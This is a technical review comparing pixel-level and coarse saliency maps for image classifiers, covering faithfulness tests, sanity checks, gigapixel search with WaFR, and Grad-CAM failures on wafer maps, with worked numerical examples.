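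| Occlusion (blurring one patch at a time) | +0.176 | +0.113 |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128 | +0.069 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 |
| LayerCAM | +0.025 | +0.015 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | +0.006 | −0.042 |
| A blob in the centre of every picture | +0.037 | −0.058 |

The first four clearly beat the random map on both sets, but no variant of Grad-CAM did on either. On the generated pictures, Grad-CAM and the central blob were clearly worse than random. A random map is harder to beat here than it would be on a picture of a goldfinch, because the evidence is spread over the frame and almost any region the test blurs contains some of it.

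RISE and occlusion, which score regions or smooth neighbourhoods, ranked above two pixel-level methods, which ranked above the Grad-CAM family, so the ranking did not follow resolution. Testing with blur may have favoured occlusion, which also uses blur. On an earlier detector, replacing blur with a flat colour reversed the advantage of the superpixel-based maps. That detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and under blur none of its maps beat the random one.

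How closely a map matched the edited area was also a poor indicator of its faithfulness. The central blob, which is made without using the detector, matched the area much better than occlusion did (average precision 0.462 against 0.256), but only occlusion passed the blurring test. A moderator who judged the maps by how neatly they covered the edited object would have preferred the blob.

### Pictures with billions of pixels

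A digital microscope slide of a lymph node can be 110,848 pixels wide, and a tumour may occupy only a tiny part of it. If an explanation map divides the slide into a 16×16 grid, each cell is 6,928 pixels wide. Testing every small square separately would give finer detail but take far too long.

In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) propose Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), a method that adds detail only where it seems to matter. WaFR first divides the picture into 16 squares, replaces each in turn with a blocky, averaged version of itself, and records the change in the classifier's score. If a square's change is more than a quarter of the largest change at that level, WaFR splits the square into four and repeats the test on the smaller squares. Finally, it hides random combinations of regions 127 times and fits a formula to the results to rank the areas it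 hasn't refined.

If at most k squares need splitting at each of ℓ levels, the search takes no more than

17 + 4kℓ

runs of the classifier. In a picture 8,192 pixels wide, reaching squares 8 pixels wide takes eight levels. If one square matters at each level, the search needs 17 + 4 × 8 = 49 runs, or 176 with the random combinations. Testing every 8-pixel square separately would take more than a million. In experiments with a single artificial target at this size, WaFR averaged between 188 and 222 runs, depending on the network.

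On real slides, the smallest unit is a patch 224 pixels wide. For each method, the table gives the number of runs on one slide and the probability that the method scores a tumour patch above a nearby patch without tumour (0.5 is chance).

| Method | Tumour patch ranked higher | Runs on one slide |
|---|---|---|
| WaFR | 0.949 | 458 |
| h-Shap (Shapley values on nested squares) | 0.922 | 27,968 |
| HSIC (statistical dependence on random masks) | 0.797 | 4,096 |
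| PartitionSHAP | 0.736 | 500 |
| Occlusion | 0.625 | 50 |

The difference between WaFR and h-Shap in the first column was not statistically significant, but the two methods needed very different numbers of runs. WaFR's median over all the slides was 176.

The search also helped with photographs of manufactured parts, some nearly 3,000 pixels wide. On Real-IAD, a collection of such photographs, 89.5% of WaFR's positive scores fell inside the box around the defect, compared with 29.8% for occlusion and 3.1% for RISE. On another collection, VisA, removing the search stage lowered WaFR's share from 66.8% to 24.6%. Finer units located the evidence more accurately here, provided that the classifiers were responding to the marked defects.

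How small an explanation's units need to be depends on the size of the cue, and these results don't show that every pixel needs its own score. A 224-pixel patch is as wide as the whole goldfinch photograph, and WaFR's map doesn't show which cells inside it look cancerous. But the largest slide, with 5.5 billion pixels, has room for about 110,000 such patches, roughly twice as many units as a pixel-level map of the goldfinch. Danese and colleagues also report that Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal features, located tumours on the slides better than WaFR did.

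WaFR works best when the evidence is concentrated. In a test with artificial targets in pictures 8,192 pixels wide, the number of runs rose from 201 with one target to 772 with sixteen. The search can also miss repeated evidence. If a slide contains two tumours and either is enough for a high score, averaging out one of them may barely change the score. The search may then leave both in large, unrefined squares, even though each tumour is small and the classifier responds to it.

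## Whether the fine detail in pixel-level maps can be trusted

If classifiers use small cues, fine maps are useful only when their detail comes from the network's use of those cues. Some of the detail is instead a by-product of how networks shrink their feature maps, and some is copied from the photograph. Masking methods also can't determine separate scores for tens of thousands of pixels from a limited number of runs.

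### Checkerboards from pooling

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, to compare gradient maps with maps from masking methods such as RISE. Low frequencies make up an image's broad light and dark areas, and high frequencies make up changes from one pixel to the next. The gradient maps had much more power at high frequencies than the masking maps did, and this extra power came from the gradient itself.

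The main source was max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest number in each small block. If a block holds 5, 3, 4 and 1, and a gradient of 0.8 reaches its output on the backward pass, max-pooling sends all of it to the 5. Average-pooling, which outputs the block's mean, would send 0.2 to each of the four numbers.

| | Cell with 5 | Cell with 3 | Cell with 4 | Cell with 1 |
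|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average-pooling | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Max-pooling leaves a checkerboard of high and zero gradients across a whole feature map. Striding, in which a filter moves more than one cell at a time, can also make gradients uneven, because some cells fall under the filter more often than their neighbours. The checkerboard appeared in both trained and untrained versions of ResNet-50, and it weakened when Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average-pooling. It therefore comes from the network's design rather than from anything the network learned.

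Their remedy, FORGrad, converts the gradient into waves, deletes those above a cut-off frequency and converts the rest back. They chose the cut-off for each network and method by trying many values on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and keeping the one with the highest faithfulness score (insertion minus deletion). They then tested the filter on another 1,280 photographs. The results for ResNet-50 are below.

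| Method | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (Saliency) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient over noisy copies) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – |
| RISE | 0.41 | – |

Filtering raised SmoothGrad's score from well below Grad-CAM's to above it, but did not improve VarGrad's. RISE scored higher still, but took 626 seconds to explain 100 photographs, compared with 48 for the filtered SmoothGrad.

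Some of the improvement is to be expected, since the researchers chose the cut-off to maximise this score. A second metric, which hides random sets of pixels and checks whether the map predicts the fall in the output, changed only from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in that metric, on which random scattered pixels scored 0.31 and random blobs only 0.14. The filter also helped less with a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. The plain gradient rose from 0.09 to 0.10, and gradient times input stayed at 0.16.

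The checkerboard is arguably a correct description of the network, since raising the 3 in the block to 3.01 leaves the output of max-pooling unchanged and the correct gradient is therefore zero. But the high frequencies added little even to the task for which gradients are best suited, predicting how the output responds to slight changes in the picture. Muzellec and colleagues found that the filtered gradient did this almost as well as the full one, while replacing the gradient with zeros, random noise or its own shuffled values gave much worse predictions.

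The reply is stronger if filtering can recover some useful detail, which depends on the cut-off. In the published example for gradient times input, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the finest remaining waves then repeat about every 22 pixels, which is not much finer than a 32-pixel Grad-CAM cell, so the filter improves this map largely by making the gradient coarse. Multiplying the filtered gradient by the photograph makes the map look sharp again, but those sharp edges come from the photograph. The best cut-off varied between networks and methods, so 22 pixels isn't a general limit.

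### Edges that survive random weights

FORGrad didn't change which methods passed the randomisation checks. Guided Backpropagation scored as well as Grad-CAM before filtering and better afterwards, yet it fails these checks.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two checks. In one, they randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the class scores down to the input, and made a new map at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network could only guess the labels of new pictures. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing what connects a picture to its correct label.

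| Method | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The signs change, but the outline of the object remains visible |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes |

The maps from Guided Backpropagation and the fine lines in Guided Grad-CAM resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The plain gradient also gives every pixel a separate score, but it passed, as did the 2021 method of Ruiz and colleagues. So the failures come from particular calculations and not from pixel-level maps in general.

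The mixed result for gradient times input comes from the multiplication, as an invented example with four pixels shows:

| Brightness | Learned gradient | Score | Random gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.2 |
| 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 | 4 | 0.0 |

Both maps order the pixels identically from brightest to darkest when signs are ignored, but their rank correlation is only 0.2 when signs are included. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird after several more blocks of layers were randomized. Someone who judged the map by its outline could easily accept one from a network that had learned nothing.

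Grad-CAM's pass depends partly on how researchers compare the maps. On the structural similarity index, a measure of visual similarity, its maps stayed about as close to their originals as Guided Backpropagation's did. Smooth blobs may score highly on this index wherever they are in the image.

Later work questioned the pictures used in the test. If a photograph shows a single object on a plain background, even a map that only traces edges will highlight the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used composite pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another the shape. On these pictures, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This modified check gives no reason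 to prefer the plain gradient.

But the new result doesn't refute the old one. To pass the modified check, a map has to pick out the right object, which a coarse map could also do. Guided Backpropagation can pass even if the lines inside that object are just the photograph's edges. Because the check uses a composite of two whole objects, it can't show whether a fine map has a line along the beak because the network used the beak.

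The original checks also require a large change where a smaller one might be reasonable. When only the top layers are randomised, the lower layers still respond to edges, so a faithful map of the altered network could keep some of the same structure. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

### Too many pixels for the number of runs

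Masking methods don't use the gradient, so they avoid its checkerboard patterns. However, each run of the classifier on a masked photograph returns only one number, which makes it difficult to work out the scores of all the units.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat this as communication over a noisy line. The message is the set of units that matter, each run (or query) transmits a little information about it, and the explanation method tries to decode it. If exactly k of d units matter and every such set is equally likely, the message contains

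H = log₂ (number of ways to choose k units from d)

bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

How much a query transmits depends on the noise. In their simplest model, the output is the sum of the visible units' scores plus random noise, and one query transmits at most

½ × log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits. If the signal's variance is 15 times that of the noise, this is 2 bits. The noise in this model also stands for the ways in which a real network departs from a simple sum, as it does when two parts of a picture matter only in combination.

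By the theorem, if H divided by the number of queries exceeds the most information one query can provide, the chance of identifying the set exactly tends to zero as H and the number of queries grow in proportion. No choice of masks or algorithm can prevent this. If the ratio is below that limit, searching through all possible sets finds the right one with probability tending to one.

For an assumed 2 bits per query, the requirements are:

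| Task | Bits | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the 5 cells that matter out of 49 | about 21 | 11 |
| Find the 10% of pixels that matter out of 50,176 | about 23,500 | nearly 12,000 |

LIME's default of 1,000 masked copies is more than enough for the first task but far too few for the second. Estimating a score for every unit, as KernelSHAP does, takes more queries. At 3 bits of precision per score, the same calculation gives 74 for the 49 cells and about 75,000 for the pixels.

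Karakaya and Ercetin first checked the theory on a problem with 12 units, of which 2 mattered. An exhaustive search began to succeed at close to the predicted number of queries. The kind of sparse regression used in LIME needed more, and ordinary regression, which resembles KernelSHAP's, needed the most. Practical methods can therefore fail even when the queries contain enough information.

They then divided a photograph of an astronaut into more and more superpixels while keeping the budget at 300 queries. The estimated map agreed well with the correct one with far fewer than 150 superpixels. Its quality fell rapidly as their number approached 300, and the correlation eventually dropped towards zero.

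The theorem may explain less of that collapse than it seems to. If the face covered 10% of the picture, finding its 30 superpixels out of 300 would take about 137 bits. At 2 bits per query, 69 queries would be enough, and the budget was 300. The theorem would explain the failure only if each query supplied less than half a bit. A simpler explanation is that regression becomes unreliable when there are almost as many unknowns as equations. Either way, adding superpixels without adding queries made the map worse.

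The experiment also used a simple formula instead of a real classifier. The formula added up the brightness inside a rectangle around the face and then added noise. This let the researchers know the correct map in advance, which the test required, but a network that recognises faces doesn't work this way.

The assumption that every set of pixels is equally likely matters even more. Relevant pixels usually cluster into beaks, wheels or faces, and a method can exploit this. A picture 224 pixels wide and high contains about 635 million possible rectangles with sides along the pixel grid. Identifying one of them, with borders exact to the pixel, takes a little over 29 bits, or 15 queries at 2 bits each. The face region in the experiment was a rectangle. High resolution takes far fewer queries when the method can assume something about how the relevant pixels are arranged than when they can matter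 in any combination. The wavelet search of Danese and colleagues relied on such an assumption to find small targets in enormous pictures with a few hundred runs.

The theorem also concerns exact recovery, but a map with a few wrong pixels might be just as useful. It doesn't apply to gradient methods, which use the network's weights directly. Their scores may be noisy for the reasons above, but not because of too few queries.

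### What averaging removes

Both kinds of noise help explain why coarse maps are often more stable. If the errors in neighbouring pixels are independent, they partly cancel when averaged, and averaging n scores divides the typical error by √n. A Grad-CAM cell covers 1,024 pixels, so averaging a pixel-level map over such a cell would reduce the noise by a factor of √1,024 = 32.

| | At one pixel | Average over the cell |
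|---|---|---|
| Typical size of independent noise | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Signal of 0.05 at every pixel | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Stripes of +0.5 and −0.5 in equal numbers | +0.5 or −0.5 | 0 |

Averaging makes the even signal stand out clearly, whereas in the pixel-level map it is hidden by noise more than six times as large. But averaging also removes the stripes, which are visible in the pixel-level map, and greatly weakens thin cues. If the outline of a beak occupies 40 of the 1,024 pixels, and those pixels each score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is only 0.04.

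Real errors are seldom independent, which weakens the case for averaging. If they come in 4×4-pixel clumps, with every pixel in a clump wrong in the same direction, a cell contains just 64 independent errors and averaging shrinks the noise only 8-fold. SmoothGrad keeps the map's resolution because it averages over noisy copies of the photograph instead of over neighbouring pixels. With 50 copies and independent errors, the noise would shrink about 7-fold. But the result describes the network's average response to noisy pictures, which may differ from its response to the original.

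### Certifying individual pixels

Supporters of fine maps have also tried to identify the pixels whose scores can withstand small disturbances. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* adds random noise to 100 copies of the photograph and makes a map of each. In each map, it marks, say, the top-scoring half of the pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. It then counts how often each pixel is marked important.

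The method certifies a pixel only if the results give high confidence that the pixel would get the same answer in more than 75% of all such noisy copies. A pixel that was important in 98 of the 100 copies would qualify, but one that was important in 60 would remain undecided and appear in grey on the final map.

For certified pixels, the answer in the smoothed map is guaranteed to stay the same if the photograph changes by no more than

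R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the strength of the added noise, τ is the required share of copies and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all the colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers a change of 0.10 in a single value, or of about 0.0003 in every value at once. An eye could not detect the second of these, so the promise is modest.

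Most fine maps failed even this test. The researchers tested 12 methods on five networks, using 100 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-18, the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels when computed at the input. LRP, another pixel-level method, did much better, and RISE did best. All the methods were more robust when the researchers computed the maps at the last spatial layer and enlarged them. The researchers suggest that coarser maps offer a better balance between robustness and finding the right object.

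LRP's result is good evidence that detail and stability are compatible, but stability is a low standard. The last-layer maps from the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation were nearly constant grid patterns. Many of their pixels were certified, yet in a test with four photographs arranged in a square, the maps identified the right photograph no better than chance. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that a measure of how much maps change under small disturbances stayed almost constant when the researchers randomised the network's layers, so a map can be just as stable when the network has lost what it learned.

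### Training networks to have cleaner maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, change the network instead of the map. They start from a simple case, a network with one layer that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a smooth function. For two similar pictures x and x′, they prove that

change in gradient ≤ maximum curvature × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

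where w contains the weights, double bars denote length, and curvature measures how quickly the slope of the function changes. A flatter function and smaller weights make for a steadier map. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but it suggests looking for a kind of training that makes them less sensitive.

The method starts with adversarial training, which searches for the tiny change to each training picture that would most increase the network's error, then trains the network on the altered picture. The method also adds a block after the network's first stage that blurs the feature maps, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. The blur reduces abrupt differences between neighbouring cells, and adding the originals preserves their detail.

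They compared plain-gradient maps from three versions of each network. Sparsity, measured by the Gini index, is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the total score. Output instability is the change in the map relative to the change in the class scores, and lower is better. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, along with accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
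|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness (pixel removal) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training concentrated the scores on fewer pixels and made the maps steadier when the researchers added noise to the picture. But it increased output instability, and adding blur reversed almost none of that increase on this dataset. Blur reversed more of it on the two other datasets, though ordinary training still had the lowest instability on both. Accuracy fell most on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with the added blur.

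Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate such maps from 1 to 5 on whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

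When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the one from the network with blur the most comprehensible, 27% chose the one from adversarial training alone, and 15% chose the one from ordinary training. Some praised the preferred maps for matching the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility. On CIFAR-10, the maps the students trusted more came from networks that made about twice as many errors on unaltered pictures. Those networks resisted deliberate attacks far better, with 54% accuracy against 5%, so the extra trust wasn't necessarily misplaced, but the students couldn't have known this from the maps.

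B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, build the explanation into the network's design. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the products. A B-cos unit, whose weights have a total length of 1, also reduces the result when the inputs don't match the weights:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × wᵀx

The cosine is 1 if the inputs form the same pattern as the weights and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the inputs are 0.6 and 0.8, and B is 2. A unit with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 has a cosine of 1 and an output of 1. If the weights are 1 and 0, the weighted sum and the cosine are both 0.6, so the output is their product, 0.36. A unit can respond strongly only if its weights resemble the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in pictures of the class.

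For any one photograph, a B-cos network without bias terms computes each class score as a weighted sum of the input values. Multiplying each value by its weight gives a pixel-level map that adds up exactly to the class score. The same is true of gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases, but nothing encourages that network's weights to form recognisable patterns. B-cos networks also receive 1 minus each colour value as an extra input. Black pixels, which are 0 in the original values, are 1 in the extra ones, so a black ball can appear in the map.

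The detail in these maps comes from the calculation that produced the label, which answers the objection that an edge detector could have produced the same detail. But each map shows only how much each pixel contributed to the label for one photograph. The weights change with the picture, so the map can't be used to predict what would happen if, for example, a bird's beak had a different shape. The maps also explain only networks built this way. A hospital that wants to check the classifier it already uses would have to convert or replace it first, and the new network might not rely on the same cues.

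## Whether coarse maps are faithful, and how to compare maps of different resolution

Noise in pixel-level maps is a reason to prefer coarse maps only if the coarse maps are faithful. A smooth map can be stable from one photograph to the next and still highlight the wrong region. Grad-CAM can go wrong in how it draws each cell of the map on the image, how it weights the feature maps, and its choice to explain the raw class score.

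### Cells that depend on most of the photograph

A Grad-CAM cell shows where a unit sits on the grid, but the unit responds to a much larger part of the photograph, called its receptive field. The field grows with each layer because filters combine neighbouring cells that already combine their own neighbours. A filter k cells wide widens the field by (k − 1) times the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells. In VGG-16, every filter is three cells wide, and pooling doubles that distance after each stage.

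| Stage of VGG-16 | Width of a cell on the map | Width of the receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 pixel | 5 pixels |
| 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 92 |
| 5 | 16 | 196 |

A map of the last convolutional layer shows each unit as a square 16 pixels wide, but the unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, is 196 pixels wide. The receptive field has about 150 times the area of the square and covers more than three quarters of a 224×224 photograph. In ResNet-50, a last-layer unit's receptive field is wider than the whole photograph.

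The mismatch is usually less serious than these widths suggest, because pixels near the centre of the receptive field have more routes to the unit. With two filters in a row, each three cells wide, the five pixels in the field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the unit. After a dozen layers the centre has far more routes than the edge, so if the weights are similar, the cell's position is a fair estimate of where the evidence is. But training can give the outer routes large weights. A unit in the middle of a horse photograph could then respond to a watermark 80 pixels away, and Grad-CAM would mark the horse instead of the watermark.

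Pixel-level maps have an advantage because a method that follows the gradient back to the pixels can trace the response to the watermark, if noise doesn't hide it.

### What averaging the gradients can do

Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradient over the grid. If the same pattern raises the class score in one place and lowers it in another, Grad-CAM can therefore highlight a region that lowered the score.

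Suppose a network has learned that yellow near the top of a picture suggests a goldfinch and yellow near the bottom suggests dandelions. It has two feature maps, one for yellow and one for feathers, and each map has only two cells.

| | Top cell | Bottom cell |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, activation | 1 | 3 |
| Yellow, gradient | 4 | −2 |
| Feathers, activation | 2 | 1 |
| Feathers, gradient | 1 | 1 |
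| Grad-CAM | 1×1 + 1×2 = 3 | 1×3 + 1×1 = 4 |
| HiResCAM | 4×1 + 1×2 = 6 | −2×3 + 1×1 = −5 |

The yellow gradients average 1, so Grad-CAM scores the bottom cell highest. HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin introduced in 2020, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps. If the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, the cells in HiResCAM's map add up to that score, which here is 6 − 5 = 1. Setting the bottom cell's activations to zero would raise the score from 1 to 6, so Grad-CAM has highlighted the evidence against the label.

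This can happen in VGG-16, whose later layers give every position its own weights, but not at the last layer of ResNet-50. ResNet-50 averages each feature map over the grid and then computes a weighted sum, so the gradient is the same in every cell and averaging it changes nothing. Neither method changes the size of the cells.

### Adding the same amount to every class

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores, so adding the same amount to every score can change the map without changing the probabilities. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) raised this problem in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* for class activation maps, the forerunners of Grad-CAM. These maps weight the network's last feature maps directly by its final weights.

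In the following example, the second network is a copy of the first, except that the weight of its leaf feature map is larger by 1 for both classes. That feature map is 0 at the bird's head and 4 at the leaves.

| | Head | Leaves | Class score (average) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, "goldfinch" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| First network, "siskin" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| Second network, "goldfinch" | 3 | 5 | 4 | 73% |
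| Second network, "siskin" | 1 | 5 | 3 | 27% |

Both networks give the same probabilities for every photograph, yet in this one the peak of the goldfinch map moves from the head to the leaves. The second network's decision between the two birds does not depend on the leaves.

CALM avoids this by training the network to treat the location of the cue as an unknown. For each cell, the network estimates the probability that the cue is there and the probability of the label if the cue is there. The map shows the product of the two, and the products add up to the label's probability. For example, if the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.85 for the head and 0.2 and 0.25 for the leaves, the map's values are 0.68 and 0.05, and the label's probability is 0.73. A hospital or factory could not apply CALM to a classifier it already has, because the network has to be trained this way.

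Pixel-level maps of the raw class score have the same weakness, since a term shared by all classes also changes the gradient. Subtracting the siskin map from the goldfinch map removes the shared term and gives 2 at the head and 0 at the leaves in both networks. By default, Finer-CAM subtracts only 60% of the second class, so part of the leaves' extra weight would remain.

### Silicon wafers and signing hands

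These examples show that a coarse map can be wrong. Recent results conflict on how often this happens in practice.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) report a clear failure in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four networks on wafer maps, which are charts showing which chips on a silicon disc failed testing, to recognise eight fault patterns and tell them from wafers without one. They used Grad-CAM for three of the networks. The fourth, a small vision transformer called ViT-Tiny, has no comparable final stage of feature maps, so they used attention rollout. At each layer, a transformer computes how much each patch of the picture draws on every other patch. Rollout averages these weights over the layer's parallel attention units, mixes the average half and half with a term that keeps each patch's own information, and multiplies the results through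 all the layers. This estimates how much each patch fed into the final decision, but the estimate is the same for every class.

They also tested the networks on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of products with and without defects, and ran RISE on both datasets. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Network and map | Wafers | Wafers, random order | Wafers, RISE | Products | Products, RISE |
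|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

On wafers, Grad-CAM was hardly better than removing pixels in random order, and with DenseNet-121 it was worse. Its maps also looked wrong. For ResNet-18, nearly the same blob filled the upper left corner whatever the fault, and the maps' correlation with the failed chips was 0.04, compared with 0.32 for Rollout.

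Coarseness alone does not explain Grad-CAM's failure on wafer maps. Its grid can be much coarser than rollout's. Rollout divides a 64×64 wafer map into 16×16 patches, whereas the last stage of Swin-Tiny, a transformer that shrinks its grid like a convolutional network, has just 2×2 cells. But Jia and colleagues also compared methods on ViT-Tiny, using the same patch size for each. Full rollout scored 0.211 on average over three training runs (lower is better), attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367, and Grad-CAM scored 0.492, which is no better than random. RISE, which draws its masks on an 8×8 grid, did best of all on wafers.

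A 2×2 grid is also an extreme case. A map that can only distinguish the quarters of a picture was unlikely to find a small cluster of failed chips, and its failure is weak evidence about the 7×7 or 14×14 grids common on photographs. On the product photographs, which were 256 pixels wide, Swin-Tiny's last grid had 8×8 cells, and Grad-CAM outperformed RISE on all three Swin-Tiny networks. The finer grid may have helped, but so may other differences: the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, they only had to separate defective products from good ones, and Jia and colleagues evaluated a single training run.

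The scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. The scores above come from painting them black. On wafers, black is the background value, so this amounts to erasing chips. When the researchers blurred the pixels instead, the order changed, with ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM doing best at 0.559 and ViT-Tiny with rollout scoring a worse 0.693. On the product photographs, a half-blackened metal nut could itself look defective, which would keep the probability of "defective" high whichever pixels were removed. That might explain why RISE scored as badly as 0.938 there, and why finer masks didn't help. With 16×16 masks, its score on ViT-Tiny rose from 0.656 to 0.989, although this test used 50 photographs instead of 200, and RISE had more cells to score with the same 4,000 masks.

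Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, judge Grad-CAM more favourably. They trained a network small enough for a phone to recognise the 38 hand signs of the Bangla alphabet, and used Grad-CAM maps to examine whether its predictions depended on the hand or on the classroom behind it. They checked the maps with deletion and insertion scores and by randomising the network's weights, and concluded that the predictions depend on the signing hand.

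This question is about location, so a coarse map suits it. But several of the signs differ only in the position of one finger, and a blob over the hand can't show whether the network used that finger or had learned to recognise individual people's hands. Accuracy was 96.4% on the ordinary test pictures but 85.2% on people whose pictures Ahmed and Syfullah had kept out of training. Some of what the network learned was therefore probably specific to the signers it was trained on, and part of that could lie inside the highlighted region.

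Each study covers only one application, so neither supports a general conclusion about coarse maps. The results needn't contradict each other, because the tasks are so different. A hand is a large object with a definite place in the picture, while a fault on a wafer may be a thin scratch or a ring around the edge.

### Removing pixels or removing patches

Another reason for caution about the wafer result is that Grad-CAM's map removes whole areas at a time, while the random order it failed to beat removed single pixels. These removals damage the image differently, so the comparison doesn't show how Grad-CAM would perform against removing blobs at random.

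Deleting 1,024 pixels from a 224×224 photograph removes about 2% of the image. If the pixels form one 32×32 block, the artificial border is 4 × 32 = 128 pixel sides long. If they are scattered so that no two touch, it is 4 × 1,024 = 4,096, or 32 times as long. Scattered deletions leave every object recognisable to a person but fill the picture with specks that may activate filters for fine texture. A block adds few edges but may hide a whole feature, such as a bird's beak. Which arrangement disrupts the classification more depends on the network, and a deletion score mixes the effect of the arrangement with the quality of the map.

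A matched baseline would separate the two. The scores below are invented, and lower is better.

| | Map | Random map of the same kind | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level map | 0.30 | 0.40 (scattered pixels) | 0.10 |
| Coarse map | 0.35 | 0.60 (blobs) | 0.25 |

The pixel-level map has better raw scores, but the coarse map gives more information about which part of the image to remove. Swapping the baselines would reverse this conclusion.

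Results in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) show how much the unit of removal may matter. The paper introduces a family of backward methods and compares them with existing ones on 565 ImageNet photographs, using the software package Quantus. One of its tests, pixel flipping, removes single pixels and tracks the classifier's output over the first 20% of them. Another, selectivity, removes square patches as implemented in Quantus. Lower scores are better on both tests, but their scales differ.

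| Map | ResNet-50, pixels | ResNet-50, patches | VGG-16, pixels | VGG-16, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5.91 | 5.03 | 10.96 | 6.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 5.17 | 4.43 | 9.24 | 5.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.15 | 4.34 | 12.47 | 5.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.81 | 4.73 | 12.82 | 6.14 |
| LRP-γ (a variant of LRP) | 4.53 | 3.94 | 10.07 | 5.01 |

Grad-CAM does worse than the plain gradient on both networks when the test removes pixels. When the test removes patches instead, using the same maps, Grad-CAM clearly beats the plain gradient and is about level with SmoothGrad. Part of the change may come from how much of the removal curve each test covers, since the early part rewards a map that finds the few most important pixels. Even so, an author could support either side of the resolution debate by reporting only one test.

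LRP-γ is a pixel-level method, yet it had the best patch score of the five methods on both networks. So patch removal doesn't automatically favour coarse maps, even though the test is designed around larger units.

### Ties in the pointing game

Tied scores can also favour region maps in the pointing game, which tests whether the highest-scoring point of a map lies within a human-drawn outline of the object. A pixel-level map usually has one highest pixel. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so all the pixels in a region tie for highest, and Quantus counts a hit if any of them lies on the object.

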